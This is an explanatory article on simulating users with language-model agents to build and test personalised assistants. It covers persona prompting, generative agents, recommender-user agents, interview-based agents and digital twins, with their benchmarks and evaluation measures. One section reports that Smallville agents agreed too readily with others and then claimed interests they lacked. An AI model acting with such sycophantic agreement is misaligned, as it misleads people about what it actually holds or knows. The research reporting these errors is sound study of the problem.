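# Simulating users with language-model agents to create and test personalised assistants

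## What simulated users are and why personalisation research uses them

A simulated user is a program, today usually a language model, that produces the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Researchers use simulated users to write conversations and to train and test assistants without having to recruit, pay and wait for real people.

A team whose assistant remembers its users may want to test whether it will still serve them well after six months. *HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test that uses simulated users with changing tastes, describes a user who likes to explore subjects through Socratic questioning. After becoming a chief executive, she wants direct frameworks instead, but she never tells the assistant. Some time afterwards she asks for advice on choosing between respect and popularity, and an assistant that still relies on her old preference will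 serve her badly. To test for this, the team needs half a year of conversations with many such people and a reliable record of what each of them wanted on each date. The team simulates the users because it has no such conversations that it may use, and collecting them would take six months, by which time it would probably have replaced the assistant.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes by making such predictions repeatedly. The prompt is the text that someone gives it to work from. After this first training, a model may continue a question with another question, so developers train it further on requests paired with good responses. This is called instruction tuning, and it makes the model behave like an assistant. Instruction tuning is one kind of fine-tuning, which means training an existing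 model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses instead of copying example answers. A person or program scores each response with a number called the reward, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of response more likely.

A persona is a written description of a person (age, job, traits, tastes) for a model to act out. The easiest simulated user to build is a role-playing simulator, which is an ordinary assistant model with a persona in its prompt and an instruction to play the part. The model is an odd fit for this role because developers trained it to help users rather than imitate them. A learned simulator is a model that developers have trained on messages real people wrote.

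### Why real conversations fall short

An assistant is personalised when its answer depends on who is asking as well as on what they ask. *AI PERSONA* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to book a restaurant for dinner. To handle it well, the assistant needs the user's address, diary, income, spending habits and tastes in food, none of which is in the request. Developers can fine-tune a model for each user or group of users, or keep a profile of the user and put it in the prompt. Wang and colleagues use a profile because retraining for every user is too costly at the scale of a real product. The profile is a list of fields with values. After each exchange, the assistant revises a value v by the rule v⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(v⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, (xₜ, yₜ)), where xₜ is the user's query, yₜ is the reply, and f is a language model prompted to revise the value.

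Testing whether a personalised assistant works requires long records of individual people. Balog and Zhai (2025), in their survey *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, give the usual reasons why such records are hard to get. They are slow and expensive to collect, and because they hold sensitive information, people outside the company that owns them rarely get access. Even the search logs of a major commercial engine would cover only part of what people want and how they behave. Logs also come from one version of one system, so they cannot show what the same users would have done with a different one. Researchers have tried using public data instead, but Wang and colleagues point out that models with no access to the user's history perform competitively on LaMP, a widely used personalisation benchmark whose tasks include guessing which paper a scholar would cite.

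Money and permission could ease the problems of cost and privacy, but even a company that had kept every conversation it ever hosted would lack some information. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can observe a user's underlying state, and that the same conversation fits several different histories of her preferences. Suppose a user who used to enjoy long explanations writes "shorter, please" in June. Her taste may have changed in March, when she took a new job, or that morning. It may also not have changed at all, and she may want a short answer only because she is on a train. The log records only when she expressed a preference, which may be weeks before or after the preference changed. A researcher could survey people every fortnight to get dated ratings, but would still have to guess what happened between surveys.

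The builder of a simulated user sets the preference first and generates the conversation from it, so the correct answer is known before the first message is written. But the builder knows only what the model was told to do, and a model told to write as somebody who values brevity can still produce messages that give no sign of it.

### Writing data, training assistants and testing them

Balog and Zhai define the goal of user simulation as building an agent that can simulate every action a specific user may take when attempting a specific task with a specific system. They doubt that anyone can build a perfect simulator without artificial general intelligence, but they also think a perfect one is unnecessary. What a simulator has to get right depends a good deal on what it is used for.

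Researchers use simulated users to generate user profiles, conversations and preference labels for training or testing an assistant. Balog and Zhai hold that the usefulness of training data often depends more on how closely its distribution matches that of real users than on how realistic the simulator is. The data as a whole should contain roughly the mix of requests, habits and tastes that real users would bring. A varied set of slightly stiff conversations might therefore be better for training than a thousand lifelike conversations with the same simulated user.

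The second use of simulated users is to train assistants. In *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, Bernard and Balog (2024) describe this training as reinforcement learning. The assistant has a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from the state of the dialogue. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ, sₜ₊₁), where sₜ is the state at turn t, aₜ the assistant's action, uₜ the user's action, R the reward and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward and the next state both depend on the user's action, so the assistant learns to suit whichever user it trained with. Bernard and Balog conclude that a simulated user for training should act as real users would in the same situation.

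Ai (2009) found in a doctoral thesis, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development*, that learning a dialogue strategy does not always require a realistic simulated user. One likely reason is that an erratic simulated user leads the system into situations that a typical user rarely creates, so training covers more of the possible dialogue.

In testing, a measurement made with simulated users, such as the share of tasks they complete, should match the result real users would produce. Bernard and Balog write this as |M(A, U) − M(A, U*)| ≤ ε, meaning that the performance M of assistant A with simulated users U* should be within some tolerance ε of its performance with real users U. Ranking assistants correctly is not enough. In their example, two assistants succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator gives rates of 5% and 80%, and another gives 15% and 25%. Both rank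 the assistants correctly, but only the second is close enough to the real rates to be of much use.

Bernard and Balog also checked whether a simulator that does well at one job does well at the other. They built a simple statistical user from each of five sets of annotated dialogues, on topics from bus timetables to shopping, then took each user in turn as the reference and compared the other four with it. In one comparison, an "impatient and critical" user behaved more like the reference population than an "impatient and positive" one did, on both of their measures of behaviour. Yet its success rate differed from the reference by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other. Across all comparisons, the behavioural and performance rankings were negatively correlated in six cases out of ten. However, a formula with hand-picked weights determined which dialogues counted as successes,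 and it included patience and attitude, which had no effect on what the simulated users did. The two rankings could therefore differ largely because of how the experiment was designed. The results are good evidence that the two aims can diverge, but they give little indication of how often this happens with real people.

A simulated user that talks to an assistant in a test often also rates it afterwards. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat producing the user's turns and judging the assistant as separate roles, either of which can go wrong on its own. They add that researchers frequently assume these simulations are faithful without checking.

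### Simulators before language models

Conversations were in short supply before chatbots, and researchers were already simulating users to make up for it. The simplest statistical simulators were tables that gave the probability of each user action based on the system's last action. Their replies fitted the previous turn but often made no sense in the dialogue as a whole. In 2007, *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, by Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, gave the simulated user a goal and an agenda to keep track of during the dialogue. The goal consists of constraints (a cheap Italian restaurant) and requests (its phone number). The agenda is a stack of things still to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. As the system speaks, the simulator adds items to the stack or removes them, and it can revise the goal. A system trained with this simulated user later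 performed well with human subjects.

In their book *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), Balog and Zhai write that the literature often misclassifies the agenda-based simulator as rule-based. The original was probabilistic, but many of its descendants do use rules, including the one in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016), which draws each user's goal from a database and hides it from the assistant. According to *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), even a simple restaurant search has many corner cases, and writing rules for them by hand is laborious and error-prone.

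Personas came from separate research on giving chatbots a consistent personality. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 short character descriptions of at least five sentences each. One describes a vegetarian who likes swimming and Maroon 5, whose father worked for Ford, and who started a job in advertising design last month. Other crowdworkers then played these characters in 10,907 conversations. The researchers trained models on these conversations, which make up the PersonaChat dataset.

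Using language models to simulate users removes most of the need to write rules by hand. Earlier simulators chose from a short list of actions, whereas a prompted model can say anything, needs no examples of the task, and can be turned into a different user by editing a paragraph of its prompt. Balog and Zhai note that such simulators make up behaviour and are hard to hold to human limits of memory, patience and reasoning. They are also harder to inspect. A researcher could stop an agenda-based simulator at any turn and read its goal and the requests it had yet to make, but a simulator built from a persona and a prompt usually offers nothing to read except the conversation.

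### Surface prompting

Surface prompting is a critical term for telling a general-purpose model in words to act as a user, with no separate variable for the user's preferences and no rule for how they change. Li and colleagues make the current form of this criticism, writing that AI Persona, the ChatBench project and several simulators for conversational recommendation all prompt a model to play the user "without a structured model of preference change". The missing variable is a preference state, which is the user's preferences at a given moment, held by the simulator and hidden from the assistant. The missing rule is a preference transition, which turns one state into the next. Without them, a simulated user such as Zhang and colleagues' vegetarian does not change over time. If a prompt written in January describes her as having started her job last month, she will still have started it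 last month when the same prompt is used in June.

The charge that simulated users have fixed preferences fits AI Persona better than it first appears to. The system has an updating rule, the one for v above, but that rule revises the assistant's record of the user. The simulated user who writes the queries plays a persona from a given profile. The charge is weaker against the recommendation simulators, because they cover single sessions, and fixed tastes seem a fair assumption for ten minutes. That assumption can fail even in a short session. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every one of them needed examples or an explanation before stating a preference on at least one feature.

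Some methods meet half of the definition. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), which tests assistants over repeated sessions, gives each simulated user a ready-made persona and three randomly assigned preferences about how the assistant should behave. These preferences are recorded, so testers can check results against them, but the method includes no step that changes them.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, make a related criticism of simulators that have to pursue a task. They say that most simulators built on language models are stateless, meaning that they sample each message uₜ directly from π(uₜ | G, H, aₜ), where π is the model, G the goal and persona, H the conversation so far and aₜ the assistant's latest message. A stateful simulator first uses an update function Φ to compute an explicit record, Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, G, H, aₜ), and then uses Sₜ to write its message. Zheng and colleagues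 used the 2007 agenda as that record. On simulated shop-customer tasks with the largest model they tried, it raised their score for sticking to the assigned goal and instructions from 73.1 to 91.3. An older method, in which the model rewrites a free-text record every turn, scored 63.1, lower than keeping no record. A state therefore helps if the simulator updates it reliably. However, the same model played the user, played the assistant and awarded the score. The score also measures how well the simulator follows a script, not how closely it resembles a person, and the agenda lists what the user has to do but doesn't record the user's tastes.

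Training on real messages does not necessarily answer the criticism either. *HumanLM* (2026) criticises prompting because it cannot adapt a model's parameters to a particular user's data, and ordinary fine-tuned simulators because they pick up surface-level language use but miss more important things about the user. For example, a learned simulator can reproduce a real customer's typos and curt tone without having a preference state.

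A prompted model may do better than its construction suggests. Its training data includes a lot of writing about people who get promoted, so if the prompt says its character is now a chief executive, it may well make the character brisker without being told to. That could be good enough for generating varied training data. But the team with the six-month question has to mark the assistant right or wrong in June on what the user wanted in June. If the model only improvised what the user wanted, the team has to infer it from the transcript, as it would with a real user.

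## How generative agents work and what was built on them

A persona prompt does not record what happens to the character after the prompt is written. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with a program that keeps notes on what happens to each character and, before each action, puts the notes that seem to matter into the prompt. The researchers used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims, with a café, a pharmacy and a college. They wanted believable characters, and none of the 25 was the user of an AI assistant, but later simulations of users and of real individuals borrowed much of the design.

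### The 2023 architecture

Each character starts as an ordinary persona, described in one paragraph. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and son Eddy, and knows some of his neighbours but has not met others. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each phrase as a separate memory.

The memory stream is the list that holds these phrases and everything the program adds afterwards. Each entry contains a sentence in plain English and the times when the program created and last retrieved it. Most entries are observations of what the character does or notices nearby, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The list soon grows too long to fit in a prompt, and summarising it doesn't help much. When the researchers summarised all the experiences of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, and asked what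 she was passionate about, she talked about collaborating on projects and keeping the café clean. With a selection of relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

To make the selection, the program gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is created. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. For relevance, a model turns the memory and the current situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then computes the vectors' cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. It rescales each of the three quantities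 so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds them with equal weights, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories first.

Suppose a generative agent plays the user who liked Socratic questioning until she became a chief executive, and an assistant asks how she would like a question answered. With made-up figures for the hours, ratings and similarities, three of her memories might score like this:

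| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Rating | Similarity | Recency (0–1) | Importance (0–1) | Relevance (0–1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes exploring subjects through Socratic questioning | 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| She has become chief executive | 72 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| She is eating breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

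For the first memory, recency before rescaling is 0.995² = 0.990. The highest value of the three is 0.995 and the lowest is 0.995⁷² = 0.697, so the rescaled value is (0.990 − 0.697) / (0.995 − 0.697) = 0.98. Her old taste scores well above the promotion that ought to have changed it. This is partly because recency is measured from the last time a memory was retrieved, so a taste that comes up often counts as recent however old it is. A real prompt has room for many memories and would probably include all three, but the model would still have to work out that the second is relevant to the first.

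Agents that can draw only on observations make shallow choices. When the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, he chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he often passed but hardly knew. The program therefore adds a second kind of memory, called a reflection. Reflection begins when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The model reads the 100 latest entries and proposes three general questions that can be answered from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about. The program retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws five conclusions from them, citing the supporting entries by number. One conclusion was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification. The program stores the conclusions in the memory stream, where later reflections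 can draw on them, forming a tree with observations at the bottom and increasingly general statements above. With reflections to draw on, Klaus chose Maria, who also does research.

The last component is planning. When the model was prompted only for what Klaus would do at a given moment, it had him eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. The program therefore has the model sketch the day in five to eight parts, divide those into hours and then divide the hours into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Plans also go into the memory stream. At each time step, the model uses what the character has just noticed to decide whether the character continues with the plan or reacts. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan. Conversation is the part of the design most like a user simulator. The model writes each line from the dialogue so far and a summary of what the speaker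 remembers about the other person.

### Believable to whom

Park and colleagues tested the agents by interviewing them with 25 questions. These covered how the agents saw themselves, the people and events they remembered, their plans, how they would react to a sudden problem such as a burning breakfast, and what they thought of other people. One hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its full memory stream, and then ranked five sets of answers by believability. One set came from the full system, three from versions that could not use some or all of the memory stream, and one from crowdworkers who had watched the replay and answered in character.

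The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games. The full system scored 29.89, the version without reflections 26.88, and the version without reflections or plans 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95, and the version with no access to the memory stream, which represented earlier methods of prompting a character, scored 21.21. The difference between these last two was not statistically significant. All the versions answered as characters that the full system had already run for two days, so the test may understate what the missing parts contribute.

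The researchers report a gap of eight standard deviations between the full system and the version without memories. These standard deviations measure the uncertainty in each TrueSkill rating, which shrinks as more rankings come in, rather than how much the answers varied. A gap of eight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answers differed greatly in quality. The crowdworkers were also a weak comparison, as the researchers acknowledge, because they were strangers playing a part they had just watched.

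In a separate run, all 25 characters interacted for two game days. The number who knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor rose from one to eight. Only Isabella knew about her party at the start, but 13 characters, including Isabella, knew by the end. Of the other 12, five turned up. Three of the remaining seven said they had conflicts, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

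The agents made plenty of errors. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure there was a party. Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a detail that came from the model's training data and not from anything in Smallville. Some agents walked into shops after closing time, and others started having lunch at the bar. Mei often greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him as always. The researchers blamed instruction tuning for the agents' stiff manners and their readiness to agree with each other.

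An evaluator could catch an answer that contradicted the notes, but nobody could check whether an answer was true of Isabella, because she exists only in the notes and whatever the model adds to them. This hardly matters for a game. But a team testing whether its assistant will suit real users needs simulated users that predict what those users would do, and even an entirely believable character may not predict the behaviour of any real person.

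Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of social systems built from such agents and found that many studies rely entirely on subjective judgements of believability. They distinguish these judgements from statistical comparisons of a simulation's output with real data. They assess the studies for operational validity, which means that the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose, and think even the most rigorous studies did not adequately show it. *Generative Agents* set out to make believable characters and tested for that, so the criticism about operational validity applies more fairly to work that borrows its architecture for another purpose and treats the 2023 rankings as evidence that it works there.

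Language-model simulations are particularly weak at capturing individual differences. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) reviewed 21 simulation papers. None explicitly claimed that its agents varied as much as real people, and 18 limited their claims to collective patterns. That limit is sensible in a study of public opinion, but a personalised assistant has to work for each individual user.

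### Preferences in a generative agent

The other characters suggested many ideas for Isabella's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These ideas did not fit her interests, but she rarely said no. Later, when asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. Park and colleagues report this as an error caused by too much cooperation. It is also a case where a generative agent's preference changed, or appeared to change.

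Isabella may have acquired a lasting interest in literature from her friends, or the model may just have given a polite answer to a leading question. It is hard to tell which, because the design has no entry that records her level of interest. Her preferences exist only as sentences scattered through the memory stream, together with whatever the model infers from them. Asking her again would only produce another answer from the same model. Reflection can turn a run of conversations about Shakespeare into a general statement about Isabella, which then influences what she does next, but no rule sets how many conversations this takes or which tastes they may affect.

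There is still a good case for the design. Evaluators ranked agents with memory and reflection well above those given only a persona prompt. Memory entries are dated and reflections cite the entries behind them, so a researcher can often trace where an idea came from, which is impossible when a model improvises from a paragraph. Real people also pick up interests from their friends without following any rule they could state, so a simulator that allows for this may be more realistic than one that defines users by a table of tastes.

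A builder can also cause a change on purpose. In Smallville, a person can speak to a character as its "inner voice", and when John's inner voice told him to run against Sam, he decided to run and told his wife and son. A team could similarly add a promotion to the chief executive's memory stream in March. The stream would then contain a dated event, but no record of how the promotion affected her taste in explanations. The sentence about Socratic questioning would also remain, because new memories don't replace old ones. After six months, the recency score would barely separate the old taste from the new one. A memory that the program has not retrieved for 30 days has a recency of about 0.03 before rescaling, so tastes recorded in January and March would both score close to zero by June unless the program had retrieved them again.

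Taken literally, the definition of surface prompting covers generative agents. That seems a little too simple a label for such an elaborate system, but anyone who needed to know what the chief executive wanted in June would still have to read her notes and guess. Later designs that use reflection specifically to change preferences are a separate case.

### Agents with a real user's tastes

Film ratings let researchers compare an agent with a real person. *On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Agent4Rec, which simulates 1,000 users of a recommender system, a program that suggests films or products. Each agent represents one person in a public dataset. For the film version, the researchers drew 25 films from the person's history, counted ratings of 3 or more out of 5 as likes and lower ones as dislikes, and had ChatGPT summarise the person's tastes.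 They left out name, age, gender and occupation. They also calculated how many films the person had rated, how far those ratings differed from the average and how many genres they covered, and sorted people into three levels on each measure.

The agents have memories adapted from the 2023 design. Factual memories record what the system recommended and how the agent responded. Emotional memories record satisfaction and fatigue, which the model reassesses after a certain number of actions. An agent sees four films at a time, chooses which to watch, rates them, and decides whether to look at another page or leave. Its satisfaction and fatigue can change during a session, but the tastes in its profile stay fixed.

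The main test gave each agent 20 items and asked it to pick out those that the real person had interacted with, none of which had been used in the agent's profile. When the person had interacted with half of the films shown, the agents classified 69% of them correctly. According to Zhang and colleagues, when they added more items that the person had not interacted with, accuracy stayed at around 65% and recall, the share of the person's actual items that the agents found, at about 75%.

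These figures are less impressive than they look. In the hardest version, only two of the 20 films were correct, and accuracy was 62%, whereas an agent that rejected every film would have scored 90%. Precision, the share of an agent's picks that were correct, fell from 69% when ten films were correct to 21% when only two were. The accuracy and recall figures imply that the agents picked about 11 films in the first case and nearly nine in the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, and it does look as if the model picks a number of films that would be plausible for a person, regardless of how many are correct. However, the dataset shows only that someone didn't rate a film, so some of the "wrong" picks may be films the person would have enjoyed but never came across.

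The agents also gave fewer ratings of 1 and 2 than real users. The researchers think this is because the model already contains information about which films are bad, so the agents avoid watching them. Real users find out by watching. This is a problem for anyone testing a recommender, because disappointed users are among the people they most need to learn about.

Some results were more encouraging. Adding the films that agents chose to watch to the recommenders' training data slightly improved predictions of held-out user behaviour. For one common method, recall rose from 0.151 to 0.157. Adding films the agents had passed over usually made predictions worse or left them about the same. The agents' choices therefore contain some information about the people they stand for. Agents also gave recommendation algorithms higher average satisfaction scores than random suggestions, between 3.75 and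 3.85 out of 10 compared with 2.93. This matches what researchers generally believe about recommenders, but the study did not compare it with satisfaction scores from the same 1,000 people.

### Agents built from two-hour interviews

A list of films provides little information for simulating a person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to conduct two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country. The questions came from an existing sociological project and ranged from participants' life stories to their views on race and policing. The interviewer could ask follow-up questions, and participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

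The agents are built more simply than the residents of Smallville. The whole transcript goes into the prompt, so there is no need to score and retrieve pieces of it. The agents still have a reflection step, but it runs only once. In that step, the language model GPT-4o goes through the transcript in four roles, as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and writes up to 20 observations in each. When a survey question comes in, the model selects the expert best placed to answer it and adds that expert's observations to the transcript. It then describes the sort of person who would choose each answer, gives reasons why this participant might choose it, and makes a prediction.

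Participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The agents gave the same answer as their participants 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random guessing. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. This is the source of the claim that the agents are 85% accurate, which is easy to misread because the figure is relative to the participants' own consistency and is not the share of answers the agents got right.

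Agents built from the two-hour interviews scored about 14 points higher in normalised accuracy than agents given simpler prompts. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and agents given a short paragraph that the participant had written about themselves scored 0.70. That paragraph is much like the one from which each Smallville character started, but on this survey it was no better than four demographic facts.

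The content of the interviews seems to have mattered more than how participants spoke. Agents given a bullet-point summary of the interview scored 0.83, and agents scored 0.79 even after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. In a test with 100 participants, agents given people's answers to other surveys and games, excluding the questions closest to the one being predicted, scored 0.76. Interviews also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups, from 12.35 percentage points with demographic prompts to 7.85.

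On personality tests, normalised correlation was 0.80 for agents built from interviews, 0.75 for those built from the short paragraph and 0.55 for those built from demographics. In economic games, however, where participants decided how to share or invest real money, the three kinds of agent did not differ significantly in average error. Predicting these decisions is closer to what a user simulator has to do than predicting opinions.

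Park and colleagues also ran five social science experiments on both the participants and the agents. Both groups showed the expected effect in the same four, and the sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.98. But that correlation comes from only five points, one of which is far larger than the rest in both groups. The effects were generally larger in the agents. In one experiment the effect was 0.33 standard deviations in people and 2.97 in agents, and in another it was 0.40 in people and 1.48 in agents. Someone who used these agents to test how a change to an assistant would affect users might predict the direction of the effect correctly but badly misjudge its size.

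Normalised accuracy has a further limitation for simulating long-term users. When a participant answers differently after two weeks, this counts as inconsistency and lowers the standard for the agent. Some of those participants may have been careless, but others may have changed their minds. An agent made from one interview has no way of changing its answers in this way, and the measure does not penalise it for that.

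### Digital twins and new questions

In this research, a digital twin is a language model given enough information about a real person to answer as that person might. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset for building twins of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises the first results, in which the twins had an accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of people's consistency with their own answers, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. The accuracy figure seems similar to the interview study's result.

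Digital twins fared poorly in a tougher test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people the twins were modelled on back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They put the same questions to the twins. They measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.833. They also measured the correlation between the twins' and people's answers across participants, which shows how well the twins' answers distinguish people who score high from those who score low.

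| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers about personality, reasoning and economic choices to the demographic facts did not significantly change the model's accuracy. It did improve the correlation, but not enough to be much use for predicting an individual. The twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person (an average difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252). The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a group of them would give a personalised assistant fewer differences to adapt to than its real users would.

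Changing the model did not fix this. Peng and colleagues had used GPT-4.1, and they also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The best correlation from any of these set-ups was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to zero. Models have moved on since then, so a better one may still fix the problem. But a more knowledgeable model can be worse at playing someone who knows less. Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions that people got wrong. They also showed no bias towards default options in a new experiment, but a strong one in a classic experiment that was probably described in the model's training data.

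Twins do better on averages. A twin-based estimate of the mean answer was off by 0.352 standard deviations on average, about as accurate as asking ten people. This could be useful for a rough first look at a question, although asking ten people is not very expensive.

The interview study found that knowing more about a person helped a lot, whereas Peng and colleagues found almost no benefit. Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated correlations across questions for each participant. An agent can score well on this measure by knowing which answers are generally popular, even if it gives nearly the same answers for everyone. That does not explain the 14-point gain on the General Social Survey, where both the interview agents and the demographic agents could rely on popular answers. Interviews may contain more relevant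 information than questionnaires, which would fit the weaker results of the survey-based agents in the interview study. Peng and colleagues' new questions were also less closely related to the information the twins were given, whereas the interviews had covered some of the same themes as the survey. Because access to the interviews is restricted, Peng and colleagues could not check how much this overlap helped.

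Later work on digital twins has tried to make better use of the information about each person. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is working out which earlier answers matter for a new question and how they should affect the prediction. Its method reads the question first and then searches the person's record for relevant evidence. In tests on Twin-2K-500, none of the alternatives that read the whole record did detectably better than this method. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality from people's writing, reports that many models stay close to the population average and can have low average error while capturing little about the individual. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. Low error is easy to achieve when most people are near the middle of a scale, but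 a simulated user for testing personalisation has to be accurate for unusual people as well.

### Training the agents on human corrections

Many systems after 2023 kept the basic architecture and added modules for basic needs, desires or long-term values. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, instead tried to improve the decisions inside the architecture. They had eight software engineers control some of the characters in 30 social events. Each time a character had to plan, act, speak, reflect or rate a memory, GPT-4o offered three options, and the engineer picked one or wrote a better one. This produced 57,239 pairs of preferred and rejected outputs.

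GPT-4o also ranked its own options. Its first choice matched the engineer's about half the time for reflections and the questions that lead to them, but only 29.3% of the time for importance ratings, where random choice would match at least 33% of the time. This is a problem for the 2023 design, because the importance rating affects both what a character remembers and when it reflects. However, correcting the ratings alone helped small language models little or not at all, and it made GPT-4o worse at doing things at the right time.

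Training on every type of decision worked much better. Gao and colleagues first fine-tuned small models on the preferred outputs, then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one. Most of the improvement came from the first step. On ten new events, Llama-3.1-8B's score for staying in role and pursuing its goal rose from 2.28 to 3.08 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for characters controlled by people. Two other language models did the scoring, and the scale is hard to interpret because even people scored little more than 3. With another trained model, the share of time characters spent coordinating events rose from 8% to 36%, and their overall use of time moved much closer to that of the human-controlled characters.

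The engineers chose options by whether an action was feasible, fitted the situation and advanced the character's goal. Gao and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for personal taste. The corrections therefore make agents more competent without making them more like any particular person. They may even make agents less realistic as users. In Smallville, four characters were interested in Isabella's party but never made plans to go. Training of this kind would discourage such lapses, though real users of an assistant often have them.

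## How a persona becomes a synthetic profile, a dialogue and a label

Builders of personalised assistants often need hundreds or thousands of different simulated users, and they rarely give each one the elaborate memory of a Smallville character. Most instead write a profile of an invented person, have a language model turn it into conversations, and keep the profile as an answer key. The assistant reads the conversations and has to work out what is in the profile or give answers that suit it. Each entry in the key is a label, the answer that a test or training run counts as right.

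### The AI Persona pipeline from start to finish

For AI Persona, Wang and colleagues started by having volunteers fill in profiles of themselves. The volunteers came from different professions and stages of life, and all used AI products regularly. Each profile has four fields. The demographics field covers age, gender, nationality, language, and career or education. The personality field lists the person's interests and Myers-Briggs type, one of the 16 types in a popular personality questionnaire. The usage patterns field describes how the person uses the assistant and what they buy, and the preferences field describes the styles and formats they like the assistant to use.

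When the researchers showed a model these profiles and asked for more, it kept describing similar people, even when they changed the examples and the randomness setting. So they had a model summarise the volunteers' profiles as brief hints, write many new hints of the same kind, and expand each hint into a full profile, using the volunteers' profiles as examples. The final set has 200 profiles.

The researchers next gave each persona reasons to talk to an assistant. They defined common scenes, such as looking for a job, and had the model adapt them to each persona and add details. For Brandon, an invented master's student in computer vision, the job-seeking scene becomes preparation for campus recruitment, with mock interviews for engineers in his field. Each scene also lists functions that the assistant could call, such as a web search. Some scenes recur in different wording because real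 users often return to the same subjects.

A role-playing simulator then reads the profile and the scene and writes Brandon's request. Wang and colleagues instruct it not to be too polite and not to ask the assistant what other information it needs, presumably because a model trained as an assistant would do both. A model discards requests that it could not reasonably answer and rewrites the others to remove traces of the persona. For example, "I'm a computer vision student, so find me some practice interview questions, and keep them short" might become "Find me some practice interview questions." If those traces remained, an assistant could tailor its answer to Brandon without having learned anything about him beforehand. The researchers checked the opening requests by hand. The resulting benchmark, PersonaBench, has over 6,000 data points.

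In a test, the simulator sends the request and the assistant replies. If the assistant calls a function, another model makes up the result. The simulator then uses a reference response, which a model wrote in advance, to help decide whether Brandon would be satisfied. If not, the conversation continues.

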